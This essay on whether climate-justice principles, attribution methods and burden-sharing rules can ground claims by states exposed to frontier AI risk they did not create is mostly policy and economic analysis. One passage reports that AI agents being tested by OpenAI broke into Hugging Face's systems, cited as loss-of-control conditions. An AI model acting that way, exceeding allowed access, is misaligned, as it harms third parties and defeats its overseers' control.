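# Climate justice as a model for countries exposed to AI risk they did not create

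## The comparison between climate harm and AI risk

Climate justice is the part of climate politics and ethics that deals with who should bear the burdens of climate change. A small group of industrial countries emitted most of the greenhouse gases, while many of the countries that face the worst storms, floods and droughts emitted very little. Since the early 1990s, governments, lawyers and campaigners have responded to this imbalance with treaty principles, legal claims and, most recently, a UN fund. Some officials and scholars now see a similar pattern in advanced artificial intelligence. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, and a serious failure could hurt people in countries that had no part in building them. The comparison appeals to the governments of those countries because it offers a vocabulary and thirty years of precedent,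 though whether the precedent fits depends on which aspects of climate harm and AI risk are compared.

### The complaint in three parts

The climate complaint is that some countries contributed far more to the problem than others, gained more from the activity that caused it, and suffer less of the damage. *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’* (Jones, 2023) reports that between 1751 and 2017 the United States produced about 25% of all carbon dioxide emissions, the European Union and the United Kingdom another 22%, China 12.7%, and India, Africa and South America around 3% each. It also reports that the disparity is greater when emissions are compared by people instead of countries. From 1990 to 2015, the richest tenth of the world's population accounted for 52% of emissions and the poorest half for 7%.

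The gains also went mainly to the wealthiest nations, which consume the most, while many of the poorest still struggle to supply energy for basic needs. The five countries at greatest risk of damage in a 2019 index that Jones cites were Vanuatu, Antigua and Barbuda, Tonga, the Solomon Islands and Guyana. Warming has also probably widened global economic inequality, by about 25% over fifty years, because it speeds growth in cool countries and slows it in warm ones.

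Set beside this, the AI complaint looks as follows.

| Part of the complaint | Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal contribution | The United States emitted about 25% of all carbon dioxide from 1751 to 2017; the whole of Africa emitted about 3% | A few companies in a few states build the most capable systems; most states build none |
| Unequal benefit | Wealth from fossil fuels went mainly to industrial countries | Gains go first to places that already have skills, data and institutions |
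| Unequal damage | Poor and low-lying countries suffer most and can least afford to adapt | A failure could spread across borders, but nobody knows which states would suffer most |

Unequal contribution carries over most easily from climate harm to AI risk. Unequal benefit also carries over, with the caveat that poorer countries may gain a great deal from AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said on a United Nations page that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist". But *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the World Bank thinks AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they quickly close their gaps in power, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund puts the possible gain for Sub-Saharan Africa at a more modest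 4% of output over ten years, under the right circumstances. A state that gains a great deal from AI has a weaker grievance about the risk, so a government should know how much its country stands to gain before it complains of unequal benefit.

The comparison between climate harm and AI risk is weakest on unequal damage. An island state can show that rising seas threaten it more than they threaten Switzerland. Nobody can yet show that AI would harm poorer states more than richer ones, and if it caused human extinction, the citizens of the countries that built it would die too. But states are still unequal before any damage occurs, because some bear the risk without building the technology, steering it or profiting much from it.

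### Frontier AI and harm that crosses borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write software, answer chemistry questions and carry out office tasks, whereas older AI systems typically did a single job. A developer state is a state on whose territory a company builds frontier AI. An exposed state has no such company, gains little from frontier AI and could still be harmed by it. Many countries fall in between, such as a rich country whose firms use frontier AI heavily but do not build it.

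The *Preliminary Report* (2026) is the first assessment by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025 to document where scientists agree and disagree. According to Le Poidevin, the panel says current systems reason at an expert level in mathematics and science, and finds that the complexity of the tasks they can do doubles every four to seven months.

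Three kinds of harm could begin in a developer state and end in an exposed one:

- Misuse: a person or group deliberately turns a system to harm, for example to break into hospital networks or to help design a virus.
- Accident: nobody intends harm, but the system fails or the people who run it make a mistake.
- Loss of human control: people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This is the definition in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

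Earlier writers on catastrophe used only two categories, which the astronomer Martin Rees called "error" and "terror". Jones recounts that these writers classed a runaway machine as an error, because researchers would have given it the wrong goals by mistake.

The line between an accident and a loss of control is disputed, and exposed states have a stake in where it is drawn. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was testing them, AI agents (systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that three conditions for loss of control had come together outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel warned that a local failure of this sort could spread across national borders. It did not predict a severe loss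 of control, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelined ordinary corporate liability. The two readings are closer than that title suggests, since the panel itself named neglected cybersecurity practice as the immediate lesson. The critics' reading is probably more useful to an exposed state, because courts and regulators know how to deal with a careless company. If a machine escapes its operators' control, everyone involved can say they did not foresee it, although that will be harder to claim after the panel's warning.

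### Harm suffered and risk imposed

Climate claims involve both harm that has already happened, such as a flooded village, and risk, which is a chance of harm that one party creates for another, whether or not the harm ever comes. Much of their persuasive force comes from harm that people can photograph. Claims about catastrophic AI rest almost entirely on risk, because no country has so far suffered a national catastrophe from frontier AI.

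Exposing people to a risk may wrong them even if the harm never occurs. Suppose a factory owner stores explosives beside a village for twenty years and nothing blows up. One view is that the owner made the villagers bear a danger for his profit, and that they could rightly have demanded an inspection or a stop at any time. Another is that they have no claim because they lost nothing. The first view is the better one to build on, and ordinary safety law already follows it by allowing inspections before an accident happens. But it supports a demand for precautions much more clearly than a demand for money.

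The remedies divide in the same way. A prior safeguard is a duty that applies before harm occurs, such as a duty to give notice of a dangerous activity, allow inspection, obtain the consent of those at risk, or limit the activity. A later remedy is a duty that applies afterwards, such as compensation. In a speech in September 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for a later remedy for climate change and prior safeguards for AI. *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech* (Slodkowski, 2026) reports that he demanded that "polluters must pay" for climate change, and that he asked the leading AI countries to share information on safety risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards. In the passages that Slodkowski reports, he did not ask anyone to pay for AI.

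Common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) is the principle in climate diplomacy that all states must protect a shared good, but to different degrees, because they differ in their contribution to the harm and their capability to address it. Governments agreed to it in 1992, in the Rio Declaration and the UN's framework convention on climate change. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied it rigidly, setting binding emission targets only for industrialised countries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country makes a pledge, but softer distinctions remain, for example over finance. Contribution and capability can place responsibility on different states, because a country that grew rich recently may have great means but a short history of emissions.

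Loss and damage is climate harm that emission cuts and adaptation did not prevent. If a town builds a sea wall and still loses land to the sea, the lost land is loss and damage. In 2022 governments agreed to create the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage (FRLD), a UN climate fund that helps developing countries with such harm. Because the fund helps after harm occurs, as a model for AI it fits harm a country has already suffered better than risk that others impose on it.

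### Guterres and Trump

Guterres has drawn the comparison more prominently than anyone else. On 16 September 2026, he told reporters that the world faced three existential threats: runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities (Global Issues, *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly*, 2026). Six days later, according to The Straits Times, he used his last address to the General Assembly to call the climate and AI crises "chapters of the same story, the story of power" and to say that developing nations should have an equal voice in both. Ministers from several developing nations made similar demands the same week.

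One sentence of the address comes close to CBDR. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* quotes Guterres as saying that governments with the greatest AI capabilities "have the greatest responsibilities to humanity". This covers only the part of the principle that concerns capability. He did not say that developer states owe more because they created the danger, which is what a country making a claim on the climate model would want to hear. He used climate change to argue about power and voice, but for managing the danger he turned to arms control. ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* describes his appeal to the Cold War, when nuclear rivals built channels to reduce misunderstanding and prevent catastrophe.

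Donald Trump spoke less than an hour later and used the same parallel to dismiss both dangers. He told the assembly that the people now warning that AI will kill everyone are "the very same people who said we'll all be dead in 12 years" from global warming. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, while conceding that "we have to be careful".

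The argument that experts were wrong about climate, so their warnings about AI should be discounted, fails on the facts. Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* traces the 12-year figure to a 2018 UN report, which projected that warming would pass 1.5 degrees Celsius in about that time, not that everyone would die. The planet has warmed by 0.45 degrees Celsius over the past 12 years, although Trump claimed it had cooled. The warnings about AI also come from different people. Kovac points out that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have themselves called for more regulation and a slower pace, and neither is a veteran of the climate movement.

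The reply still shows a drawback of the comparison. When a government ties AI risk to climate change, it gives opponents of climate policy a reason to reject both, and the United States, the AI-developing country that exposed countries most need to persuade, has left the Paris Agreement twice under Trump. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told the reporters that Trump and Guterres both push people "to pick a team". He would rather hear them debate which mechanisms give people control over autonomous systems.

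### Jones's case and the older literature

Jones gives the comparison its fullest scholarly basis, although her main subject is global catastrophic risk in general, not AI. She criticizes researchers' habit of looking for a culprit who blunders or attacks. Later researchers also considered institutions and systems, but Jones argues that they still left out justice, and that this omission distorts their understanding. Her example is the common description of climate change as the sum of small choices by everyone in the world. That description presents the problem as a failure of coordination and leaves out the difference between an American and a Bangladeshi share of the emissions.

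Jones also makes a practical argument. Rich governments, especially the United States, treated equity as an obstacle and pressed every country to cut emissions without offering the poorer ones help. The poorer countries refused, and three decades of disagreement followed. Jones sees a chance to settle questions of fairness at the start with newer risks, which diplomats have argued over for less time.

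That lesson rests on one case, and a sceptic could read the case differently. Jones herself notes that Kyoto's rigid split between two groups of countries proved problematic once emissions in China, Brazil and South Africa had grown. A crude form of fairness, rather than a lack of it, may therefore have held up agreement. It is safer to accept her weaker claim that states bearing a disproportionate share of a risk will raise the issue whether or not they are invited to, so negotiators should prepare for it. She mentions AI only in a list of subjects that need such research, alongside nuclear weapons, biological risks and volcanoes.

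*Common but Different Futures* (Ray, 2021), an earlier report for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, directly connects CBDR and AI, but for another purpose. It starts from unequal capacity. Only two of the top ten countries in a 2020 index of government readiness for AI were outside North America and Europe. The report then turns to pollution. Information technology as a whole produced an estimated 1.8 to 2.9% of global emissions in 2020, and one study estimated that training a single language model emitted five times as much carbon dioxide as a car does in its lifetime. These figures predate today's frontier systems by several generations.

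Ray recommends that developing countries explore common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) for the climate impact of AI before a small group of powerful actors fixes the terms of the debate. *Common but Different Futures* (Ray, 2022), her own summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, calls this a revival of the principle. She wants states to share responsibility for carbon, which they can measure in tonnes. Applying CBDR to dangerous AI would mean sharing responsibility for a hazard that has no comparable unit, so her proposal is a precedent for using the term in AI policy more than for applying the principle to AI risk.

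Most other writing that connects AI to climate justice covers similar issues to Ray's report. Down To Earth's *Climate justice hangs in the balance* argues that flood-prediction tools built on data from New York or Berlin will not help villages in Mozambique. Global Policy Journal's *Towards Sustainable AI for Climate Action* discusses poorly paid workers in the Global South who label data for companies in the North. These are real grievances that a government may well want to press, but they concern inequality, labour and AI's carbon footprint. Neither these two articles nor Ray's report builds a case about catastrophe, and Jones, who does write about catastrophe, leaves AI for later. An exposed state that wants to model a claim about catastrophic AI on climate justice will therefore find very little existing work to build on.

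### What a claimant has to do

Such a state would have to get through five steps, and a failure at any of them weakens the claim:

1. Establish the facts: who creates the danger, who gains and who is exposed. This includes attribution, which means tracing a harm, or a share of it, to a particular source.
2. Choose a rule for dividing responsibility and defend it against the alternatives. Past contribution, present capability and benefit received can each give a different bill.
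3. Find a legal duty. The main candidate is the no-harm rule of customary international law, under which a state must take care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm to other states. The standard of care is due diligence: reasonable effort to prevent harm, with no guarantee that none occurs.
4. Organise allies. The climate model here is the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), the negotiating group of small island and low-lying coastal states.
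5. Design a remedy, and decide how much of it should consist of prior safeguards and how much of later remedies such as a fund.

At each step, the claimant also has to ask whether AI is similar enough to climate change for the precedent to hold. Climate harm adds up from countless small contributions, so no single power station is enough to flood an island. With frontier AI, one identifiable company could cause the harm by itself. That would make the harm easier to attribute and make it possible to inspect or stop the activity in time.

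## Measuring who causes the harm, who gains and who is exposed

A state that complains of an unequal burden first has to show that the burden is unequal. For many years climate negotiators did this by comparing emissions. More recently, researchers have estimated how much income one country's emissions cost another, and how much heat damage a single oil company caused. A state making a claim about AI would need an equivalent for every step in those calculations, and so far only some exist.

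### Shares of emissions

Evans (2026), in *World's biggest historic polluter*, estimates that the United States has emitted 542 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1850, more than a fifth of the total humans have released from fossil fuels, cement and land clearing. The American share is larger than the combined share of the 133 lowest-emitting countries, where more than 3 billion people live.

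Carbon dioxide makes up only about three-quarters of annual greenhouse gas emissions. *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries* (Beynon, Wickstead and Veale, 2026) also counts the other gases, mainly methane and nitrous oxide. To add the gases together, it uses a standard conversion based on how much heat each traps over a century, so a tonne of methane counts as 27 to 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The table gives the paper's results from two datasets, alongside each country's or group's contribution to the rise in global temperature.

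| Country or group | Share of all greenhouse gases, 1850–2024 | Share of warming |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18.2–19.5% | 17.7% |
| China | 12.6–15.1% | 13.0% |
| European Union | 11.9–13.3% | 10.5% |
| Russia | 5.2–7.4% | 7.0% |
| India | 4.9–5.2% | 4.8% |
| Brazil | 4.6–4.8% | 5.3% |
| Least developed countries | 3.5–5.5% | 6.1% |
| Small island developing states | 0.4–0.7% | 0.7% |

Small island states are below 1% in both datasets, partly because few people live there. The complaint still holds, because these states could have cut their emissions to zero without noticeably slowing warming.

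Other shares depend heavily on what one counts. Jones's figure for Africa is around 3%, but sub-Saharan Africa alone accounts for 4.5 to 6.6% when the total includes methane and land clearing. The developed countries listed in the 1992 climate convention have produced about half of all greenhouse gas emissions since 1850. Their share rises to 62% for carbon dioxide alone, excluding land use, and falls to 36–39% for all gases since 1990. Assigning colonial emissions to the ruling power adds about five percentage points to their share of all gases since 1850.

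The 23 developed countries that have a formal duty to provide climate finance have produced 36–39% of all greenhouse gases since 1850, according to emissions data. Beynon polled dozens of colleagues and contacts, including some climate negotiators, and almost all of them thought the share was at least 60%. Opponents in a negotiation can easily correct a government that repeats the higher figure, so governments should say which gases, years and countries their figures cover.

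### From one country's emissions to another country's income

An emission share shows who contributed, but not who lost or how much. In 2022 Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin, climate researchers at Dartmouth College, published a study that tried to fill this gap for every pair of countries. Anyone can download the estimates from Dartmouth's *National attribution of historical climate damages*, which offers three ways of counting emissions. With the United States as the emitter, the calculation runs as follows:

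1. Emissions to global warming: the researchers ran a simple climate model with all historical emissions, then ran it again without American emissions from 1990 onwards. The difference in global temperature is the American contribution. They did the same for each of 174 countries.
2. Global warming to local temperature: some places warm faster than others. Using larger climate models, the researchers estimated how much each country warms for each degree of global warming. In the tropics it is about 0.6 to 0.7 degrees, and near the poles more than 1.5.
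3. Local temperature to growth: they took temperature and income records from 1960 to 2014 and estimated how each country's economic growth changed in hotter and cooler years.
4. Growth to income: they recalculated each country's income history with the growth it would have had without American emissions, and compared the result with what actually happened.

The third step determines which countries lose and which gain. The researchers assumed that growth depends on temperature T through β₁T + β₂T², after allowing for rainfall, lasting differences between countries and worldwide shocks in each year. One extra degree therefore changes growth by β₁ + 2β₂T. In the data β₁ is positive and β₂ is negative, so extra warmth speeds growth in a cold country and slows it in a hot one.

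To isolate the American share, the researchers calculated the damage from all human emissions and subtracted the damage from everyone else's emissions. This matches the "but for" test that courts often use, under which a defendant's conduct caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it.

For 1990 to 2014, the study attributes more than $1.8 trillion in losses to emissions from the United States and a similar amount to emissions from China. Together with Russia, Brazil and India, they account for $6 trillion in losses, about 11% of one year's world output. American emissions lowered income per person by around 1 to 2% across much of South America, Africa and South and Southeast Asia, but raised it by more than 3% in Canada, Russia and Scandinavia. The study reports gains and losses separately because a gain in Canada does not help a farmer in Ghana. The poorest fifth of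 countries had almost no effect on anyone else's income and suffered the largest relative losses.

### How far to trust the estimates

Each step adds uncertainty, which an emitter can use to deny responsibility. Callahan and Mankin therefore repeated the calculation with many different settings, producing up to two million estimates of the damage one country did to another in a given year. They counted a loss only if the results with and without the emitter differed by a statistically significant amount. About a third of countries met this standard. For the five countries that American emissions hurt most, the range of estimates does not include zero.

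The test can also give very different results for countries with similar emissions. Pakistan's carbon dioxide emissions averaged 35 million tonnes of carbon a year and Bolivia's averaged 32 million, but the study ties Pakistan to $130 billion in losses and Bolivia to none. Bolivia's emissions surely did some harm, but too little for the method to detect, so a zero in these tables does not mean that a country caused no harm.

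The choice of start year matters even more. If counting starts in 1960 instead of 1990, the damage attributed to many European countries rises by over 400%, while the figures for developing countries rise only modestly. No measurement can settle which year is right, because the choice is part of the argument over rules for dividing the bill.

A newer study, led by Marshall Burke at Stanford University, gives much higher figures. Stanford's *Past greenhouse gas emissions will cost global economy trillions* (2026) reports that American emissions since 1990 have caused more than $10 trillion in damage worldwide, including $500 billion in India and $330 billion in Brazil. Nearly $3 trillion of the damage was in the United States itself, whereas in the 2022 study rich emitters as a group gained overall. If Burke's team is right, the large emitters have also harmed themselves, and an exposed state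 should report its losses as a share of income, because poor regions still lose far more by that measure.

Much of the gap probably comes from different estimates of how long the damage from a hot year lasts. Burke's team found that the effects persist for a long time, and including these lasting effects made the damage it attributes to Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, nearly five times as large. When Callahan and Mankin tested delayed effects in 2022, their totals barely changed. Economists still disagree about this, and their damage estimates differ widely even when they use similar data and methods.

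Economic estimates can also be wrong. In December 2025, researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany withdrew a separate study of climate damage from the journal *Nature* after two published critiques. According to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the changes needed were too large for a correction, and the team will submit a new version. A claimant should cite several estimates and make sure its case does not depend on any one of them.

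Noah Diffenbaugh, one of Burke's co-authors, says their approach gives too little weight to sea level rise and leaves out harms that do not show up in economic output, such as the loss of a cultural homeland. Small island states often care most about these harms, so a bill based only on lost income would leave out much of their complaint.

### Tracing heat damage to companies

*Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) applies the same method to companies by removing one fossil-fuel producer at a time from the climate model. It uses extreme heat, measured as the temperature of the five hottest days of each year, instead of average temperature, and assumes that an economy recovers from such heat within two or three years.

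By one estimate, Chevron's products account for about 0.025 degrees of the warming the world had seen by 2020. The resulting heat losses across the world economy from 1991 to 2020 come to $1.98 trillion, with a 90% range of $0.79 to $3.57 trillion. For all 111 producers in the data, the total is $28 trillion, with a range of $12 to $49 trillion.

The estimates are weaker for single events. Chevron's share of the losses from India's 1998 heatwave is estimated at $1.9 billion, and the range stays above zero. For the 2010 Russian heatwave, the central estimate is $2.8 billion, but the range runs from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. A claimant who can prove that a company caused harm overall may still be unable to prove that it caused harm in a particular heatwave.

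Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) found in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* that climate change made 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 more likely and more intense, and that each of 180 fossil-fuel and cement producers contributed. Because this result concerns heat rather than economic losses, it does not depend on the disputed link between temperature and economic growth.

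The company figures are open to two objections. First, they include the carbon dioxide that customers release when they burn the fuel. One can reasonably hold either Chevron or the country whose drivers bought the petrol responsible for those emissions, but including both in the same total would count them twice. Second, the figures leave out what people gained from the energy. Callahan and Mankin acknowledge that courts may have to weigh those benefits, but argue that a drug's benefits do not excuse a manufacturer who hides its side effects.

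### Why the same hazard hurts some countries more

Economists separate a hazard, the potential threat, from vulnerability, how badly it would hurt a given place. CORE Econ's *Climate justice*, a teaching text, uses the distinction to explain why climate damage is so uneven. Farming makes up more of a poor country's economy, so it loses more working hours and more of its harvest to heat. Poor countries also have fewer air conditioners, and in hot places without them, factories produce less, pupils learn less and more people die. One study cited in the text found that an extra degree is associated with a 1.4% drop in income, but only in low-income countries.

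The same text reports rough projections for 2030. The poorest half of the world's earners would bear 74% of relative income losses, although they produce 10% of emissions and own 2% of the wealth. The richest tenth would bear 3% of the losses, while producing 47% of emissions and owning 74% of the wealth. A claimant on AI would ideally present the same three measures together, showing each group's share of the damage, its contribution to the cause and its wealth.

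### Who builds frontier AI

The AI equivalent of an emissions table would list frontier models by the developer's country and computing power by the country that hosts or controls it. Most countries would have zero or close to it. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) note in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that advanced models are mostly developed in the Global North and China. On this measure, an exposed state's share is even smaller than a small island's share of carbon emissions.

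Such a table would still be a poor measure of contribution to risk. Physicists can calculate how much carbon dioxide would cause the same warming as a tonne of methane, but nobody knows how to convert a number of chips into an amount of danger. A company with half the computing power of its rival may create more risk if it secures its systems badly or skips tests. A count of chips or models shows only who could cause a disaster.

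AI risk can also be hard to assign to a single country. An American company may run its models in a data centre in the Gulf for customers in Europe. If a criminal then uses one of them to attack a hospital in Kenya, the risk could count against the country of the company, the data centre or the criminal. The company's home state is usually the best starting point for a claimant, because its government can inspect the developer before anything goes wrong. But claimants need to justify that choice, just as climate accountants do when they assign the emissions from making traded goods to a country.

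### What poorer countries stand to gain and lose

The International Monetary Fund's 4% gain for Sub-Saharan Africa and the far larger gain the World Bank hopes for are both conditional, so a country with daily power cuts should not count either as expected income.

Abungu and colleagues argue that the balance could even be negative. They wrote for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, about "highly capable AI", meaning systems that match or exceed humans at economically valuable tasks. In 2024, they expected such systems within five to ten years. They argue that these systems would affect the whole world but do disproportionate harm in countries with weak institutions, recurring wars and economies built on cheap labour.

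Their economic argument is that AI could undercut the low-cost labour on which many poorer countries compete. If AI can do telemarketing or IT support more cheaply, firms in rich countries have less reason to send that work abroad and may automate it at home. If robots later take over manual work, factories could move to rich countries too. Poorer countries would lose export income, while the gains from higher productivity would go to countries with better infrastructure and more skilled workers. Poorer countries would then have less money for health and schools, and less bargaining power with rich countries.

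This is plausible, and the first part concerns work that companies have already moved abroad and could move back. But the argument relies on forecasts and covers possible gains in less detail. A country with few doctors might benefit more from a cheap medical system than a country with many. Whether lost export work outweighs such gains will differ by country, so an exposed state should make its own estimate, starting with how many of its people work in call centres, software services and export factories.

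Losing those jobs is also a different kind of harm from a catastrophe, because it could result from the AI working exactly as its makers intended. In a claim about risk, a government should deduct lost export income from the gains, after checking whether any growth estimate it quotes has already subtracted it.

Abungu and colleagues complete their case with five more dangers: deadlier armed conflict, lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation, the loss of cultural standing, and a failure to align AI with human values, which could kill many people or everyone. The conflict argument rests on a measurable difference in exposure. Africa alone had around 31 conflicts involving states in 2020, and AI could make weapons more effective in existing wars. Extinction fits their case least well because it would not spare rich countries.

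Myanmar is an example of how an imported technology can spread faster than a country can guard against its harms. Less than 1% of the population had internet access in 2011, and about 44% had it by 2020. Platforms built by foreign companies gave people information and new ways to earn a living, but they also spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence. One case cannot show that AI will do the same, but it is better evidence than a forecast because the harm happened.

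A claimant can use the distinction between hazard and vulnerability to decide what to look for in cyberattacks and pandemics. If the same malicious software reaches hospitals in two countries, the country with spare equipment and specialists who can restore the records will lose less. But a poorer country may also run fewer of its hospitals on networks, which would protect it. In a pandemic, poorer countries are more clearly at a disadvantage, since a country that has to wait for imported vaccines and has few intensive-care beds will probably lose more lives per infection. A government could document both kinds of vulnerability with figures it mostly has already, such as how long hospitals took to recover from past outages and how long the country waited for vaccines.

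### Gain per point of risk

Even if two countries face exactly the same danger, they may get very different things in return. Suppose State A builds frontier AI and State B does not. Assume that:

- each faces a 1% chance over ten years of an AI disaster that would hurt both equally badly;
- over the same ten years, AI adds 20% to State A's GDP and 4% to State B's;
- these gains already allow for any industries that AI destroys.

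The 1% risk and State A's 20% gain are invented for the example, while State B's 4% gain matches the International Monetary Fund's estimate. The gain per point of risk is the percentage gain in GDP divided by the risk in percentage points. State A gets 20 ÷ 1 = 20, and State B gets 4 ÷ 1 = 4, so A gains five times as much for the same risk. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption.

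| Assumption | State A | State B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both face a 1% risk | 20 | 4 | 5 to 1 |
| Weaker defences raise B's risk to 2% | 20 | 2 | 10 to 1 |
| Better power and skills raise B's gain to 10% | 20 | 10 | 2 to 1 |

If both states face the same risk, the size of that risk doesn't change the ratio. At a 5% risk the figures would be 4 and 0.8, which is still five to one. An exposed state can therefore show that it gets a worse deal without proving how likely a disaster is, which nobody can currently do. It needs only the two gains and a reason to think both states face the same risk.

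The ratio does not show whether the risk is worth taking for either state. It also treats a point of GDP as equally valuable everywhere, although an extra 4% may do more for people in a poor country than 20% does in a rich one. A developer state would certainly make that argument, and State B should be ready to answer it, probably by pointing out that only State A chose the risk.

### The missing link

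To put a price on AI risk, a country seeking compensation would need to estimate the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. It would then have to show how much of that loss comes from a particular developer's conduct. This would mean estimating how much that conduct, such as skipping a test or leaving a system poorly secured, raised the chance of a serious failure, how likely the failure would be to reach the country, and how much loss it would cause there.

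Nobody has measured that whole chain for AI. Climate researchers could do it because they had physical models of warming and more than fifty years of temperature and income records for most of the world. AI has no comparable record of disasters. The break-in at Hugging Face has a known source, but one incident is not enough to estimate how much OpenAI's testing practices raised the chance of a disaster such as a banking collapse in Senegal.

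An exposed state can assess the last part of the chain itself. Its central bank and ministries can estimate what a week without electronic payments, electricity or a working port would cost, whatever caused the disruption. Assessing the earlier parts requires information that developers hold, including test results and records of near misses, so a claimant might reasonably demand access to it first.

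The gap also matters less for some demands than for others. Governments agreed to common but differentiated responsibilities in 1992, thirty years before Callahan and Mankin linked one country's emissions to changes in another's income. Emission shares and a credible account of the danger were enough for governments to agree on a principle. An exposed state is in a similar position on AI today. It has good grounds to ask for inspections and warnings, but not yet to claim compensation from anyone.

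## Choosing a rule for dividing responsibility among states

Once a claimant has shown who contributes to a danger, who gains and who bears the risk, it still has to say who should pay and how much. Philosophers who write about climate change mostly use three rules: those who contributed to the harm should pay, those who benefited from the activity behind it should pay, or those who can most easily afford it should pay. In climate talks, a poor country can often avoid choosing among them because the rich industrial countries owe the most under all three. For AI, each rule divides the costs among states quite differently.

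### The contributor pays

In *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), the philosopher Henry Shue based his first rule on the lesson, taught by parents everywhere, that you should clean up your own mess. If a country gains from an activity and leaves others with the burdens without their consent, they can demand that it carry extra burdens, at least until it has given up the advantage it gained at their expense. This goes further than the "polluter pays" rule that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 1974. The OECD rule requires only that prices include the cost of future pollution, so it doesn't cover past pollution.

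The usual objection is excusable ignorance. Factory owners in 1850 did not know that burning coal would warm the planet, so it seems unfair to blame their countries for the warming. Shue replies that this confuses punishment with responsibility. Ignorance makes it unfair to punish those countries by charging them double or triple the cost of the damage, but not to expect them to deal with the damage itself. If one group could create problems and leave another to fix them, the second group would in effect be the first group's servants.

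Simon Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, thinks this is too hard on people who could not have known. He works through several other replies:

- Nobody has been able to plead ignorance since about 1990. That is true, but it doesn't cover earlier emissions.
- Emitters had reason to suspect a problem before 1990 and should have been careful. Perhaps so, but someone who merely suspected a harm surely owes less than someone who knew about it, and there is no obvious way to say how much less.
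- Countries kept emitting after they knew, so they would have done the same earlier. Caney considers this likely, but he objects that it treats people as guilty of a wrong they never had the chance to avoid.

Caney's own solution is that emitters who could not have known they were causing harm should pay for it, but only up to the amount they gained. Suppose that stepping on a certain patch of ground hurts someone on the other side of the world. A walker who could not have known this would have good reason to object to a bill for the harm, but her objection would be much weaker if every step had also earned her money. Under Caney's rule, a country whose early emissions did $50 billion of damage and left it $20 billion richer would owe $20 billion, and the other $30 billion would have to come from somewhere else.

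The second objection is that many of the emitters are dead. Caney accepts that the contributor rule cannot be applied to them, but much of the carbon is recent. By a 2009 count, half of all the carbon released from fossil fuels and cement since 1751 had entered the atmosphere since the mid-1970s. To address the older emissions, Shue compares a child born in Belgium in 1975 with one born in Bangladesh. The Belgian child had emitted nothing, but could expect better medical care, food and schooling because Belgium had industrialised. Shue argues that the generations of a rich country are therefore connected, and that later generations inherit its debts along with its wealth.

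### The beneficiary pays

In his example of the Belgian child, Shue has really moved to a second rule, under which people owe something because they benefited, whether or not they caused harm. This rule has another advantage for climate change. Some philosophers argue that no ordinary driver's emissions make a difference to global warming. If so, very few individuals would owe anything under the contributor rule, but drivers would still owe something under the second rule because they have benefited from cheap energy.

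The rule faces a difficulty because many beneficiaries never asked for the benefit, and some, like the Belgian child, could not have refused it. Caney's limit eases this difficulty, because people who give up only what they gained from a harm end up no worse off than if it had never happened. Similarly, someone who innocently inherits a stolen painting still has to return it. But people cannot return good schooling or a childhood vaccination, and an heir who has already spent an inheritance would have to find the money elsewhere. The rule therefore suits states and companies, which hold lasting wealth, better than individuals.

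Rich countries sometimes argue that the rule applies to poor countries too, since they also benefited from industrial medicine and technology. Shue answers that poor countries mostly paid for what they received, and often went into debt to do so. The same answer works for a clinic in Ghana that pays a monthly fee for an AI system, since the clinic has already paid for its benefit. It works less well for free services, and a government whose citizens use them heavily should probably subtract that benefit from its claim.

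### The able pay

Shue's second principle is that when several parties have to contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. To show why, he imagines three people with yearly incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900, in a place where nobody can survive on less than $750. If each gives a third, the richest pays $3,000 and the poorest only $300, but the poorest is left with $600 and cannot survive. Shue adds a separate principle, a guaranteed minimum, under which nobody who lacks the essentials should have to bear the cost of cooperating.

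The Blog of the APA's *Introducing Climate Ethics* (2021) points out that if the duty to pay doesn't depend on who caused the harm, it is unclear why anyone owes it. Critics also worry that the ability-to-pay rule could discourage good behaviour, because a country that saves money by consuming less becomes more able to pay and so owes more. Shue accepts that incentives matter, but he says that the reward people need for producing more doesn't have to be unlimited.

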